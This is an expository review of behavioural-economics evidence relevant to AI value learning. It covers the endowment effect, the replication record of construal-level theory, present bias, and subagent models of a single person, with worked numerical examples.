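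A person's buying price for a lottery ticket gives a value learner hardly any information about their selling price. This is a worse problem than a gap of fixed size, which the learner could correct by subtracting a constant. Mugs might be less of a problem, because people presumably differ a lot in how much they want a mug, and those differences could show up in both prices. Everyone wants the money from a lottery ticket, so there are smaller real differences to show up in both prices.

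### Loss aversion

Prospect theory explains the endowment effect by loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A common way to write it uses a value function v and a number λ:

v(−x) = −λ × v(x), where x > 0 and λ > 1

With λ = 2, losing $10 feels as bad as gaining $20 feels good. Suppose that gaining a mug is worth $4 and that gains of money count at face value. A chooser compares two gains, so she switches from the mug to the money at $4. A seller would lose the mug, which counts double, so she asks for $8. A buyer would lose money, which also counts double, so she pays only $2. In general, the selling price is λ times the chooser's price, and the buying price is the chooser's price divided by λ.

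If this is right, people who are more loss averse should have larger gaps. Chapman and colleagues tested this by also measuring loss aversion over risky bets. One measure was the largest loss a person would risk on a coin flip that could win them 5,000 points. Someone with λ = 2 would risk up to 2,500. About half of the participants were loss averse on each of three measures, but the more loss-averse people did not have larger gaps on any of them, and on one they clearly tended to have smaller gaps.

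Results on this link are mixed. Dean and Ortoleva found a positive correlation among Brown University students in 2019, and so did Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann in 2022, using a physical object and a sample of Germans who were not students. Fehr and Kübler, also in 2022, found no link in a representative German sample. Loss aversion could still be correct if people have one λ for mugs and another for money. But this explanation fits less well with the study by Chapman and colleagues, who used lottery tickets so that both the gap and the losses would be in money. And if every good can have its own λ, the λ for mugs does little more than restate the gap between the selling and buying prices of mugs.

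### Bad deals

Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed in 2012 that people dislike trading on terms that look unfavourable. Suppose a woman gets $3 worth of enjoyment from a mug that costs $6 in the shops. She will pay no more than $3 for it, but if she owns it, she will not sell it for less than $6, because that would feel like a bad deal. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) summarises the proposal as a rule that she pays no more than the smaller of her own value and a reference price, here the shop price, and accepts no less than the larger.

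This explanation fits several of the findings. A token is worth what the experimenters will pay for it, so it has no separate market price and there should be no gap. Selling prices for lottery tickets may be close to expected value because people think that is a fair price. The explanation also allows buying and selling prices to be unrelated. If the reference price is higher than what the good is worth to a person, her buying price reflects her taste and her selling price reflects her idea of the market. The explanation fits Knetsch's mugs and chocolate bars less well. Swapping a mug for a chocolate bar is a bad deal only if the bar sells for less in the shops, and then the opposite swap should be a good deal. Yet most students in both classes kept what they had.

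### Caution about one's own tastes

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from the idea that people are unsure how much they value things. In their model, Cautious Utility, a person has a set W of utility functions that all seem plausible to her. Each function v assigns an option p a certainty equivalent c(p, v), which is the amount of money that would be just as good as p. She values the option at the lowest of these amounts:

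V(p) = inf c(p, v), taken over every v in W

Suppose she thinks a mug might be worth $3 or might be worth $7, and someone proposes a trade at $5. If she buys, the worst case is that the mug is worth $3 and she loses $2, so she declines. If she already owns one and sells it, the worst case is that it is worth $7 and she again loses $2, so she declines that trade too. The most she would pay is $3 and the least she would accept is $7. Neither utility function treats losses differently from gains, so the gap comes entirely from her uncertainty and her caution. (A committee of subagents, each with one of these utility functions and a veto over trades, would arrive at the same two prices.)

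A chooser in this position has nothing to lose. She compares a sum of money with a mug that might be worth only $3, so she switches at $3, just as a buyer does. The three explanations therefore differ in where they put the chooser:

| | Buyer | Chooser | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (mug worth $4 as a gain, λ = 2) | $2 | $4 | $8 |
| Avoiding a bad deal (mug worth $3 to her, $6 in shops) | $3 | $3 | $6 |
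| Caution (mug worth $3 or $7) | $3 | $3 | $7 |
| Median prices, 77 students | $2.87 | $3.12 | $7.12 |
| Median prices, 117 students | $2.00 | $3.50 | $7.00 |

In the first experiment, the choosers' median was close to the buyers', as caution and the avoidance of bad deals both predict. In the second, the sellers' median was twice the choosers', and the choosers' was 1.75 times the buyers', which is close to what loss aversion predicts with a λ of about 1.9. The groups had only about 26 students each in the first experiment and 39 in the second, so chance could account for the difference between the two results. Later studies do not settle the matter. According to Yechiam and colleagues, Novemsky and Kahneman found in 2005 that choosers' values were close to buyers' prices, but two other teams did not replicate this.

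Other evidence also supports caution as an explanation. If caution causes the gap, the gap should be larger for goods that people know less well, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that reviews of decades of experiments find this. They add that information about a good's value can shrink or eliminate the gap. In a 1994 study of people who were unsure of their preferences, participants tended to pick selling prices above the middle of their range of uncertainty and buying prices below it. The model can also produce the choices that Allais described, because caution lowers the value of gambles but not of sure sums of money, which are worth the same under every utility function. The model does not require a link between the endowment effect and loss aversion over risk, so it is consistent with Chapman and colleagues' results.

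Caution can't explain the 30% of Chapman and colleagues' participants who set a higher price when buying than when selling. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow for "incautious" people, who use the most favourable utility function instead of the least favourable one, but this covers the exceptions only by adding a second type of person. The model can also explain why the two prices are unrelated only if the top of a person's range is unrelated to the bottom, which seems odd if someone who likes a thing more has a higher range overall.

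Chapman and colleagues cite a 2016 study, by a team that included List, in which people with trading experience had lower selling prices for consumer goods but similar buying prices. This raises another doubt, because if experience simply made people surer of their tastes, we might expect their buying prices to rise as well.

### What the mug is worth to its owner

Suppose a woman would pay at most $3 for a mug but asks $7 for one she owns. An AI system that manages her household gets an offer of $5 for it. If she asked for $7 because she misunderstood the question, the system should explain the question and ask again. Otherwise, whether it should sell depends on why she asks for more than she would pay.

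If loss aversion explains the gap between her prices, whether the system should sell her mug for $5 depends on whether the pain of giving it up counts. Kahneman and colleagues consider loss aversion a fundamental characteristic of preferences, not a mistake. On that view, the mug is worth $7 to her now, and selling it for $5 would make her worse off. But she may forget about the mug within a day, and then the price she would name as a chooser better measures what she would miss. Under the equations above, that price is the square root of 3 × 7, or about $4.60, so the system should take the offer. We cannot tell from her trades which view is right, because more than one combination of values and biases would produce them.

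If she is avoiding a bad deal, the mug is worth $3 to her, and her selling price mostly reflects what mugs cost. Selling it for $5 would leave her $2 better off, but she might still resent having sold a $7 mug for that price. The system would have to decide whether her resentment matters in itself or only comes from a rule of thumb that usually protects her from being cheated.

If she is being cautious, she has not settled on a value between $3 and $7, so observing the same two prices again will not reveal one. The system could keep the mug for now, since she would turn down the offer herself, and help her find out how much she likes it. A week of using it might be enough. Nothing in the model favours valuing the mug at the midpoint of $5, which is too high if she is avoiding a bad deal.

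## Experiments on near and distant choices

Just as the price people put on a mug depended on whether they already owned it, some choices depend on when people make them. Suppose a woman agrees in March to give a talk in November, then wishes in late October that she had refused. A system that learned only from her answer in March would infer that the talk is worth the work to her, but it would infer the opposite if it had watched her in October instead.

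Cases like this have two common explanations, and the evidence for them is of very different quality. According to construal-level theory, from psychology, the woman thinks of a distant talk as a chance to share her ideas, and of a talk next week as slides and train times. Economists who study time inconsistency look instead at what people choose, and ask whether they prefer one option in advance and the other when the moment comes, without having learned anything new. The woman might think of the talk in the same terms all year and still find the work harder to face once it is due.

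### Construal-level theory

*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) proposes that the further away an event is in time, the more people represent it by a few abstract features that convey its essence rather than by concrete details. The theory now covers four kinds of "psychological distance": time, space, social distance (how unlike oneself another person is) and likelihood, where improbable events count as distant.

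People may think about distant things more abstractly because abstract descriptions stay useful over longer distances. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of asking someone to play a CD, which only makes sense where people have CDs, whereas asking them to play some music makes sense almost anywhere.

Liberman and Trope (1998) began these experiments in *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions*. In one experiment, 32 people imagined doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between a description of how people do it and a more abstract description of why. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions.

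In another of their experiments, students made real choices between academic assignments that differed in how interesting and how difficult they were. They gave relatively more weight to interest when the assignment was for the distant future, and to difficulty when it was for the near future. Liberman and Trope describe this as a difference between desirability (how good the result would be) and feasibility (how easy it is to get). They consider desirability more abstract, so the theory predicts that it will matter more in distant choices.

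The woman who accepted the talk fits this pattern, but someone whose values never changed would fit it too. A student knows how busy she is this week but may not know how busy she will be in two months, so it could be sensible for her to worry more about difficulty when the deadline is close.

The economist Robin Hanson took up the theory on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where he calls the two styles of thinking near mode and far mode. In a 2009 post, *A Tale of Two Tradeoffs*, he suggests that far thinking is better suited to making a good impression, and near thinking to making decisions that work. If so, the values people express in far mode should be more idealistic than their conduct in near mode. For example, someone might sincerely say that she will give a tenth of her income to charity one day, but give nothing this month.

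If Hanson is right, a system that asks people about the distant future will learn their ideals, while one that watches what they do will learn something else. His view goes beyond the claim that distance makes people think abstractly, because an aim like "getting rich" is as abstract as a nobler one like "helping the poor".

### A replication in 78 laboratories

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much larger test of whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people. A computer randomly assigned each person to a near or far version of one of the four kinds of distance. Everyone then filled in all or part of the Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire about locking doors and similar activities. Each effect below is the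 far group's average score minus the near group's, in standard deviations (d). A positive number means that the far group chose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near version | Far version | Effect (95% interval) | Original effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Space | A new flat just outside one's own city | A new flat outside a distant city | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 |
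| Social | A person much like oneself | A person quite unlike oneself | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | No single original |
| Likelihood | A friend with a 95% chance of moving house | A friend with a 5% chance | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | No single original |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but less than a tenth of its original size. People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The original effect of 0.92 would have made a difference of nearly four descriptions. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who imagined next year would have the more abstract score about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% under the original effect.

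The effect of social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, probably because of the questionnaire. Calderon and colleagues had other people rate the descriptions, and the abstract ones scored as clearly more positive. For example, "showing friendliness" sounds better than "saying hello". People in the social-distance experiment were describing someone else's actions, and they seem to have chosen more positive descriptions for a person like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the descriptions were, the effect fell to 0.006.

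The same adjustment raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, because imagining next year made less difference on items where the abstract description was much more positive than the alternative. If distance made people idealistic, we might have expected it to make more difference on those items. This is only weak evidence against Hanson, since an abstract description like "securing the house" hardly expresses an ideal.

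A poor questionnaire could also hide a real effect. Before the main study, the lead researchers tested five measures of abstraction by telling people directly to think in abstract or concrete terms. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended, showing a large effect (d = 1.42), so it can detect abstract thinking when there is a lot of it. But the form only covers the contrast between why and how, while the theory also predicts, for instance, that people will sort distant things into broader categories. The effect of time also varied across the 19 activities, with five showing it clearly and another five clearly showing the reverse.

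Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance changes abstraction, not whether it changes what people choose. They excluded studies in which people rated desirability and feasibility, so the result of the experiment with the academic assignments could still hold. But the theory says that distance affects choices by making people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues point out that if distance barely does this, it is hard to see how it could have the large effects on choice that earlier studies reported. In that case, those effects must have another cause or be much smaller than they looked.

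### Why the older experiments found more

Soderberg and colleagues had combined 267 experiments and found a reliable, medium-sized effect on both abstraction and the judgements and choices that are supposed to follow from it. One possible reason for the contrast with the multilab study is that small experiments reach statistical significance only when they happen to observe a large effect.

The median experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants. With 35 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.48 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.08 standard deviations, nearly all such experiments would fail to detect it, and the few that did detect it would overestimate it by a factor of six or more. If journals then published mainly the significant results, the average published effect would be far too high, however many experiments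 went into it. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Maier and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg and colleagues' data in a 2024 preprint, using statistical methods that correct for this kind of selection. They estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero, and found many more positive results than experiments of that size should have produced. Such corrections depend on assumptions about how the selection worked, so their estimate would be less convincing without new data that supported it.

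Other replications had similar results. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two earlier experiments on likelihood, using more than a hundred people each time instead of 20 and 34, and found no effect. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a SIPS conference in Budapest, reports replications of 20 randomly sampled published studies of the theory, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals and 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10 (a d of about 0.2). Because the studies were sampled at random, the researchers could not have picked out weak ones, but the conference abstract gives too little detail to judge how well they carried out each replication.

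Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) forecast that the multilab project would find effects below 0.2, and presented this as a prediction registered in advance. The three effects in the direction the theory predicted were all well below 0.2.

### Objections to the multilab study

The journal that published the multilab study also published two commentaries on it. One of them, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defends the theory. It argues that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that some translations lost the meaning of the original materials. It also argues that some of the distance manipulations were weak or confusing, and that the manipulation checks did not test the actual manipulations.

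These objections have some merit. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants later failed a question about when they had been asked to imagine the activities. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded these people, the estimate was still 0.08, though the interval now just included zero. They also found no evidence that the effects varied by country or language. Such variation would be expected if bad translations had hidden a real effect in some places.

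The complaint about the checks is harder to answer. Participants rated how distant a scenario felt, but the scenario came from one of the experiments they had not taken part in. They rated next year as much further away than tomorrow, so the manipulation was not weak in that sense. However, rating a distance is easier than keeping it in mind through 19 questions. Someone who forgot about next year after the third question would answer much like someone who had been told tomorrow.

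Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood took more care with this in an earlier experiment, reported in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021). They had students select the date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their lives then, and they excluded anyone who got the date wrong. Among the remaining 485 students, they found an effect of 0.276, with an interval from 0.097 to 0.455. They had registered their analysis beforehand, so they could not have tried several and reported the best one. But they also list an unpublished experiment by Bar-Anan with 897 participants, which found an effect of −0.18.

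The first commentary reports an effect of time both in a new experiment and in a reanalysis of some of the multilab data. Using reaction times, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found a link between abstraction and time, though mostly for the future and hardly at all for the past. This fits poorly with a theory in which last year and next year should be equally distant.

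*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, the other commentary, also questions the design and the measures, but it is mainly about how psychologists should judge theories. It favors revising a theory openly as evidence accumulates over declaring it a success or a failure. This seems reasonable for a theory with so many parts, but it is less help to an engineer who has to decide now whether to build the theory into a system.

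Imagining a more distant future probably makes people describe their actions a little more abstractly. The effect may be as large as 0.3 standard deviations when they imagine it carefully. Even then, someone who imagined next year would score as more abstract than someone who imagined a nearer time only about 58% of the time, so a value learner could infer very little from an event's distance about how someone is thinking.

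### Hyperbolic discounting

People could reverse their choices over time even if distance did not change how they think at all. It is enough that they discount the future in a particular way, counting a reward for less the longer they have to wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a delayed reward is

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose a woman's k is 1, with delays in days, and she can have either $100 or, one day later, $110.

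| When the $100 is available | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 55 | $100 |
| In 9 days | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |

A month ahead, she plans to wait for the $110. Nine days before the first payment, she changes her mind, because an extra day's wait matters much more when it starts now. Going from no delay to one day doubles the number she divides by, from 1 to 2, and a 10% larger reward can't make up for that. Going from 30 days to 31 raises it from 31 to 32, or about 3%, which a 10% larger reward easily offsets.

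Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each day of delay. Suppose a person who discounts by 5% a day can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth $104.50 to her now, so she waits. If both rewards are delayed by a month, their values shrink by the same proportion, so she still prefers the $110. Even a very impatient person, who discounts at a much higher rate, would make the same choice at both delays.

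A k of 1 makes the arithmetic easy, but it is far too high for most people, since it means that $100 in a month is worth about $3 today. For this pair of payments, the formula gives a reversal only if k is above 0.1, and even at 0.1 she would value $100 in a month at $25. Economists therefore often use a different model, which David Laibson popularised in 1997. It discounts exponentially but also multiplies the value of everything delayed by a factor b. (Economists usually write b as β, but machine learning researchers use that letter for how reliably a person chooses.) A person with b below 1 has present bias.

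Over a few weeks, ordinary discounting is small enough to ignore. With b = 0.9, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 now, so she takes the $100. When both payments are about a month away, she multiplies both amounts by 0.9, which gives $90 and $99, so she prefers the $110. With these amounts, she reverses her choice if b is below 100/110, or about 0.91.

### Asking the same people twice

Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) give a typical example of the reversal. Someone may prefer $5 now to $10 tomorrow, and at the same time prefer $10 in 366 days to $5 a day earlier. Researchers often treat such a pair of answers as evidence of time inconsistency, but it is really a prediction. To find out whether she will change her mind, they have to come back and ask her again. Consider three questions:

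| When we ask | The choice |
|---|---|
| Today | $100 today or $110 in a week |
| Today | $100 in four weeks or $110 in five |
| In four weeks | $100 that day or $110 a week later |

The questions in the last two rows are about the same payments on the same dates, so she is time inconsistent if her answers differ. An experiment that takes place on one day can include only the first two rows. If her answers to those differ, we can predict a reversal only by assuming that she will be as keen on immediate money in four weeks as she is today. But she may need $100 today to pay her rent and expect her salary before the end of the month. In that case she could take the money now and still keep to her plan later.

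Yoram Halevy's experiments in *Time Consistency: Stationarity and Time Invariance* (2015) included all three kinds of question. At least half of the participants were time consistent, but about a quarter of those had given different answers to the two questions about today's and later payments, so a test on one day would have wrongly predicted that they would reverse their choices. About half of the participants who did reverse had given the same answer to both questions, so the same test would have missed them.

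Present bias cannot explain why this last group changed their minds, since someone with present bias should already favour immediate money on the first day. Some may have needed money more, or less, than they had expected, which would be new information rather than inconsistency. Others may have been nearly indifferent and answered carelessly.

Money is also a poor way to test for present bias. Someone who receives $100 today doesn't have to spend it today, and someone who needs to spend money today can often borrow it. A person who thinks sensibly about money should choose between two payments based on interest rates and whether she trusts the experimenter to pay, so her choice may be weak evidence of how much she cares about enjoying herself now. Work is a better test because doing it on a particular day takes time that day.

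In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger used this idea by having about 80 Berkeley students divide boring tasks, such as transcribing Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students decided a week before the first date, and again when it arrived. They gave roughly 9% more work to the first date when they decided in advance than when they had to start at once. The estimates of b were about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money. With b at 0.97, $110 tomorrow is worth $106.70, so the typical student would have waited for the money.

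Random error should have moved work towards the first date as often as away from it. The possibility that the students turned out to be busier than they expected is harder to rule out. But the researchers also offered them a way to make their earlier decision more likely to count, and 59% took it when it was free. The students who had put off more work tended to want it more. Someone who expected only a busy week would want to stay flexible, so this suggests that many of them knew they would be tempted to put work off and preferred not to. Few were willing to pay for the restriction, though, so they may not have minded putting work off much.

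### How strong present bias is

In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, a meta-analysis of 62 papers, Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang (2021) found an average b of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to report results that showed strong present bias. After correcting for this, they estimated an overall b of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.92.

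Unlike the effect of distance on abstraction, present bias remains after correcting for selective reporting. But its estimated size varies widely between studies, partly because researchers asked about it in different ways. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided a budget between earlier and later dates. They too found present bias on average and modest selective reporting. In the experiments with money, the estimates depended on how soon the supposedly immediate payment arrived. If participants have to wait until the evening for "today's" money, the experiment may not be offering them an immediate reward.

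Estimates of b from a single day also have the weakness that Halevy found, because people who look present biased may not later reverse their choices. The study of Greek letters is more direct evidence of reversals, but it is one study of students at one university, and its average b of 0.9 does not show whether a particular student's b is 0.7 or 1.

### Which conflicts a value learner should expect

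Suppose an AI system plans a woman's week. On Sunday, she asks it to set aside Thursday evening for her tax return, and on Thursday she tells it to move the work to next week. The system should predict this kind of reversal, since the effort is immediate and the benefit comes later. It should treat a reversal as less likely when she chooses between two sums of money, unless she needs the cash or plans to spend it straight away.

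One postponed tax return would tell the system little. She might have had a bad day at work, or have been unsure on Sunday. Present bias becomes a better explanation if she keeps postponing unpleasant jobs when they fall due, rarely brings one forward, and asks the system not to let her move them. A system that recorded only her final decisions could not see this pattern. It would need to keep her earlier plans as well, along with the time at which she made each one. (Some theorists go further and treat Sunday's planner and Thursday's procrastinator as separate selves.)

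The system has much less reason to expect that questions about next year will bring out a more idealistic set of values than questions about tomorrow. People may well promise more than they do, but this could be because promises don't bind them and they like to look generous when asked. Present bias could also produce the gap, since giving money next year costs nothing today. To test Hanson's explanation, researchers could offer people one binding choice about donating next year's income and another about donating this month's, and see whether people are more generous in the distant choice. Present bias could also explain that result, so researchers would also need to offer a choice between two dates well in the future, where present bias should make no difference.

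## Models of one person as several agents

A woman who sets aside Thursday evening for her tax return, then puts it off when Thursday comes, seems to want two different things. Perhaps she contains two subagents who disagree. A subagent is a part of a person modelled as having its own preferences. The idea appeals to value learning researchers because each subagent might have a utility function even if the woman as a whole has none. But "part of her wants to and part of her doesn't" can explain anything she does, so a useful model has to specify who the subagents are, what each one wants, and what happens when they disagree.

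### The planner and the doers

In standard consumer theory, removing options never makes a consumer better off. Yet Shefrin and Thaler (1978) point out in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* that people used to put money in Christmas clubs, savings schemes which for many years paid no interest. An ordinary savings account seemed better, except that it was easier to withdraw money from.

The economist Robert Strotz had offered an explanation in 1955. Someone who does not discount exponentially can foresee that she will abandon today's plan, so she binds herself to it now. Shefrin and Thaler think this explanation is incomplete. Suppose that at three in the afternoon a man wants fish for dinner, but by dinner time he wants meat. If he shops at three and knows this, the change in his preferences doesn't determine which he should buy. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because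 he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, so he would do well to phone in his order at three. Both men's preferences change, but only the second man regards his later preferences as a mistake.

Shefrin and Thaler therefore add a member who can judge the others. If a person lives for T periods, the model has T doers and one planner. Doer t decides how much to consume in period t, written c<sub>t</sub>, and gets satisfaction Z<sub>t</sub>(c<sub>t</sub>) from it. He cares about no other period. The planner cares about all of them, and has the utility function

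V(Z<sub>1</sub>, Z<sub>2</sub>, …, Z<sub>T</sub>)

The doers conflict because they share one budget. Say a person has $300 for three days, and each day's satisfaction is the square root of that day's spending. The first doer would spend all $300, getting a satisfaction of about 17 and leaving nothing for the other two. A planner who maximizes the sum of the three satisfactions would spend $100 a day, for a total of 30.

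The planner cannot spend the money herself. Like an employer, she can change the doers' incentives, for example by making them feel guilty, or limit what they can do, as a Christmas club does. Thaler and Shefrin (1981) published the model under the same title, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described it as one of Thaler's main contributions when he won the economics prize.

A system that learned from the $300 alone would learn only the outcome of the struggle. It would learn more about V from the restrictions that the person places on herself, since only the planner has a reason to want them. It would still need a reason to favor the planner, and the model doesn't provide one, because Shefrin and Thaler assume that the person shares the planner's view of her temptations.

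### Self-control at a price

Levine and Fudenberg (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, put a price on restraint. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, who enjoy the same things she does but care only about the present. She can make a short-run self behave differently, at a cost. In the simplest version the cost depends on how much enjoyment he gives up:

cost = γ × (enjoyment of the most tempting option − enjoyment of the chosen option)

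Suppose cake would give a diner 10 units of enjoyment now, while fruit would give her 4 now and 8 later through better health. Her long-run self prefers fruit, by 12 to 10, but has to make her short-run self give up 6 units now, and this self-control lowers her total by γ for each unit given up. If γ is 0.2, the total for fruit falls by 1.2 to 10.8, and she still chooses fruit. If γ is 0.5, it falls by 3 to 9, and she eats the cake. Either way she would be better off in a restaurant that served no cake, where she would get the full 12.

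Fudenberg and Levine also use the model to explain experiments in which people resist temptation less well when they have something else on their minds, such as a long number to remember. In the model, self-control is harder when the mind is busy. *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* shows that if each further bit of self-control is harder than the last, the model can even produce the choices that Allais described, by violating the Independence condition.

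The lifespan of a short-run self is an awkward feature of these models. If each self lives for exactly a day, it cares fully about a reward in 23 hours and not at all about one in 25 hours. People respond to delay much more smoothly. In *Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) concede that a fixed lifespan cannot fit this evidence, and let each short-run self live for a random length of time.

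A single self can also explain this behavior. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had already written down axioms for one person who has preferences over menus and finds temptation unpleasant. Levine and Fudenberg acknowledge that the base version of their model is consistent with those axioms. So the diner might have two selves, or she might be one person who dislikes turning down cake, and her choices of restaurant and dessert will not reveal which. Levine and Fudenberg argue that explaining the effect of a busy mind requires relaxing the axioms. That counts against this particular single-agent model, but a single agent who finds temptation harder to bear when she is busy would behave in the same way.

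### Bargaining with later selves

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, leaves out the planner and models a person as a series of selves, each in charge for a moment. All of them discount hyperbolically, and each would like to indulge now and have the later ones abstain. Each self holds back because she treats her own choice as a precedent, thinking, "If I smoke today, I will smoke every day."

An example shows why a precedent can matter so much. Suppose a woman discounts by the hyperbolic formula, with a k of 1 per day, and can have $100 at once or $180 a day later. She will face the same choice again every ten days.

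| When the choice comes | Value today of $100 at once | Value today of $180 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 90 |
| In 10 days | 9.1 | 15 |
| In 20 days | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| In 30 days | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| All four | 117.1 | 118.8 |

She takes the $100 if she considers only today's choice, but waits if she believes that today's choice will settle all four. Her tastes and discounting are the same in both cases, and only her belief about what today's choice means for the others differs.

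A lapse weakens a person's belief that she will keep a personal rule, and the rule depends on that belief. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) gives a formal model of this, in which people remember their past motives imperfectly and so judge their willpower by what they have done. A woman who gives in once has evidence that her willpower is weak, which gives her less reason to hold out next time. This can happen to a single person with an imperfect memory, so describing her as several selves mostly means that she no longer knows everything she knew earlier.

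A value learner could badly misread choices that follow a personal rule. Suppose a former drinker refuses a single glass of champagne at her sister's wedding. A system that treats this as a choice between one glass and none will infer that she dislikes champagne, when she may love it and be refusing it to keep a rule against drinking. If she later breaks the rule and drinks every night for a month, the system will infer that her tastes have reversed. To infer her preferences correctly, it would have to model what she thinks each choice predicts about the next.

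### The master and the slave

So far, every member has wanted roughly the same goods, at different times. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes two members with entirely different aims, as a test case for proposals to extract a person's preferences and make them consistent.

Dai's "master" stands for the unconscious mind, which wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave" stands for the conscious mind, which wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want. The slave alone controls what the person does and says, but the master controls the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its values. For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory to win status as a mathematician. Years later, when politics seems a more promising route to status, the slave will suddenly find mathematics pointless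 without knowing why.

The model explains how someone can sincerely want power in order to do good and then lose interest in doing good once she has power. One commenter objected to the mathematics example, arguing that too few people gain status from mathematics to explain the effort and talent that go into it. This is a fair objection to the idea that the master chooses interests shrewdly, but it does not rule out a cruder process that produces obsessions, only some of which bring status.

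Dai admits that the model ignores akrasia, which is failing to do what one thinks best. To fix this, Scott Alexander proposed a version in 2010 in which the unconscious controls actions and the conscious mind mainly talks. The conscious mind professes admirable goals, and it has to believe in them because most people are bad liars. But if a person never acted on these goals, other people would notice, and eventually the person would too. The unconscious therefore acts on them just often enough to keep everyone convinced.

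Alexander gives the example of crossing the street to avoid a beggar. He could have given the beggar money if he wanted to, or walked past if he didn't. On his model, refusing a direct request would damage his belief in his own compassion, and giving would cost money, so his unconscious has him avoid being asked. But someone with a single set of preferences could behave the same way if she dislikes refusing people face to face.

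The two versions have opposite implications for how a value learner should treat evidence. If Dai is right, a woman's words and actions both come from the slave, and they will agree until the master changes the slave's values. What the system learns will then depend on when it collects its evidence. If Alexander is right, her words and actions come from different agents, and the system should look at where they differ.

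### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's 2019 post *Why Subagents?* approaches the subject through the theory of preference. Suppose someone prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom to one with either alone, and prefers either of those to plain cheese. Between pepperoni and mushroom, she keeps whichever she has, even if we add a penny to the other. This is a gap in her preferences rather than a tie, because someone who considered the two equally good would swap for the extra penny.

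Her preferences contain no cycle, so no dealer can drain her money through a series of trades, but no utility function fits them. Wentworth observed that they can be modeled as a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and the committee makes a trade only if neither objects.

The result holds for any finite set of options and any preferences over them that are transitive and free of cycles. For each pair of options between which the person has no preference, the committee has two members. Both have complete rankings that respect all of the person's actual preferences, but each ranks a different option in the pair above the other. If the person prefers A to B, every member agrees. If she has no preference between them, at least one member objects to swapping either for the other. The committee's unanimous preferences are therefore exactly the person's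 own.

The endowment effect follows from this model. Suppose one member of the committee values a mug at $3, another values it at $7, and both value money equally.

| Offer | Member who values it at $3 | Member who values it at $7 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a mug for $2 | Gains $1 | Gains $5 | Buys |
| Buy a mug for $5 | Loses $2 | Gains $2 | Refuses |
| Sell a mug for $5 | Gains $2 | Loses $2 | Refuses |
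| Sell a mug for $8 | Gains $5 | Gains $1 | Sells |

A committee member who values the mug at v gains v − p if the woman buys it at price p, and p − v if she sells it at that price. Every member gains from a purchase only if p is below the lowest v, and from a sale only if p is above the highest. So the woman buys only below $3 and sells only above $7, without any member making an error or fearing a loss. Cautious utility, in which a single person is unsure what the mug is worth, leads to the same two prices.

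The committee differs from the cautious person in the case of the choosers, who had no mug and picked between a mug and a sum of money. Offered a mug or $5, both members prefer either to nothing but disagree about which to take, so the unanimity rule gives no answer. Wentworth accepted that in such cases the outcome depends on details that the preferences leave out. The choosers in the mug experiments typically switched from the mug to money at a sum near the bottom of the committee's range, so the committee model would need an explanation for why the $3 member so often prevailed.

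The committee model, like caution, cannot account for people who set a higher price when buying than when selling. If any single member could approve a trade, the woman would buy a mug at up to $7 and sell one at anything above $3. But a dealer could then repeatedly sell her a mug for $6 and buy it back for $4, and she would lose $2 each time.

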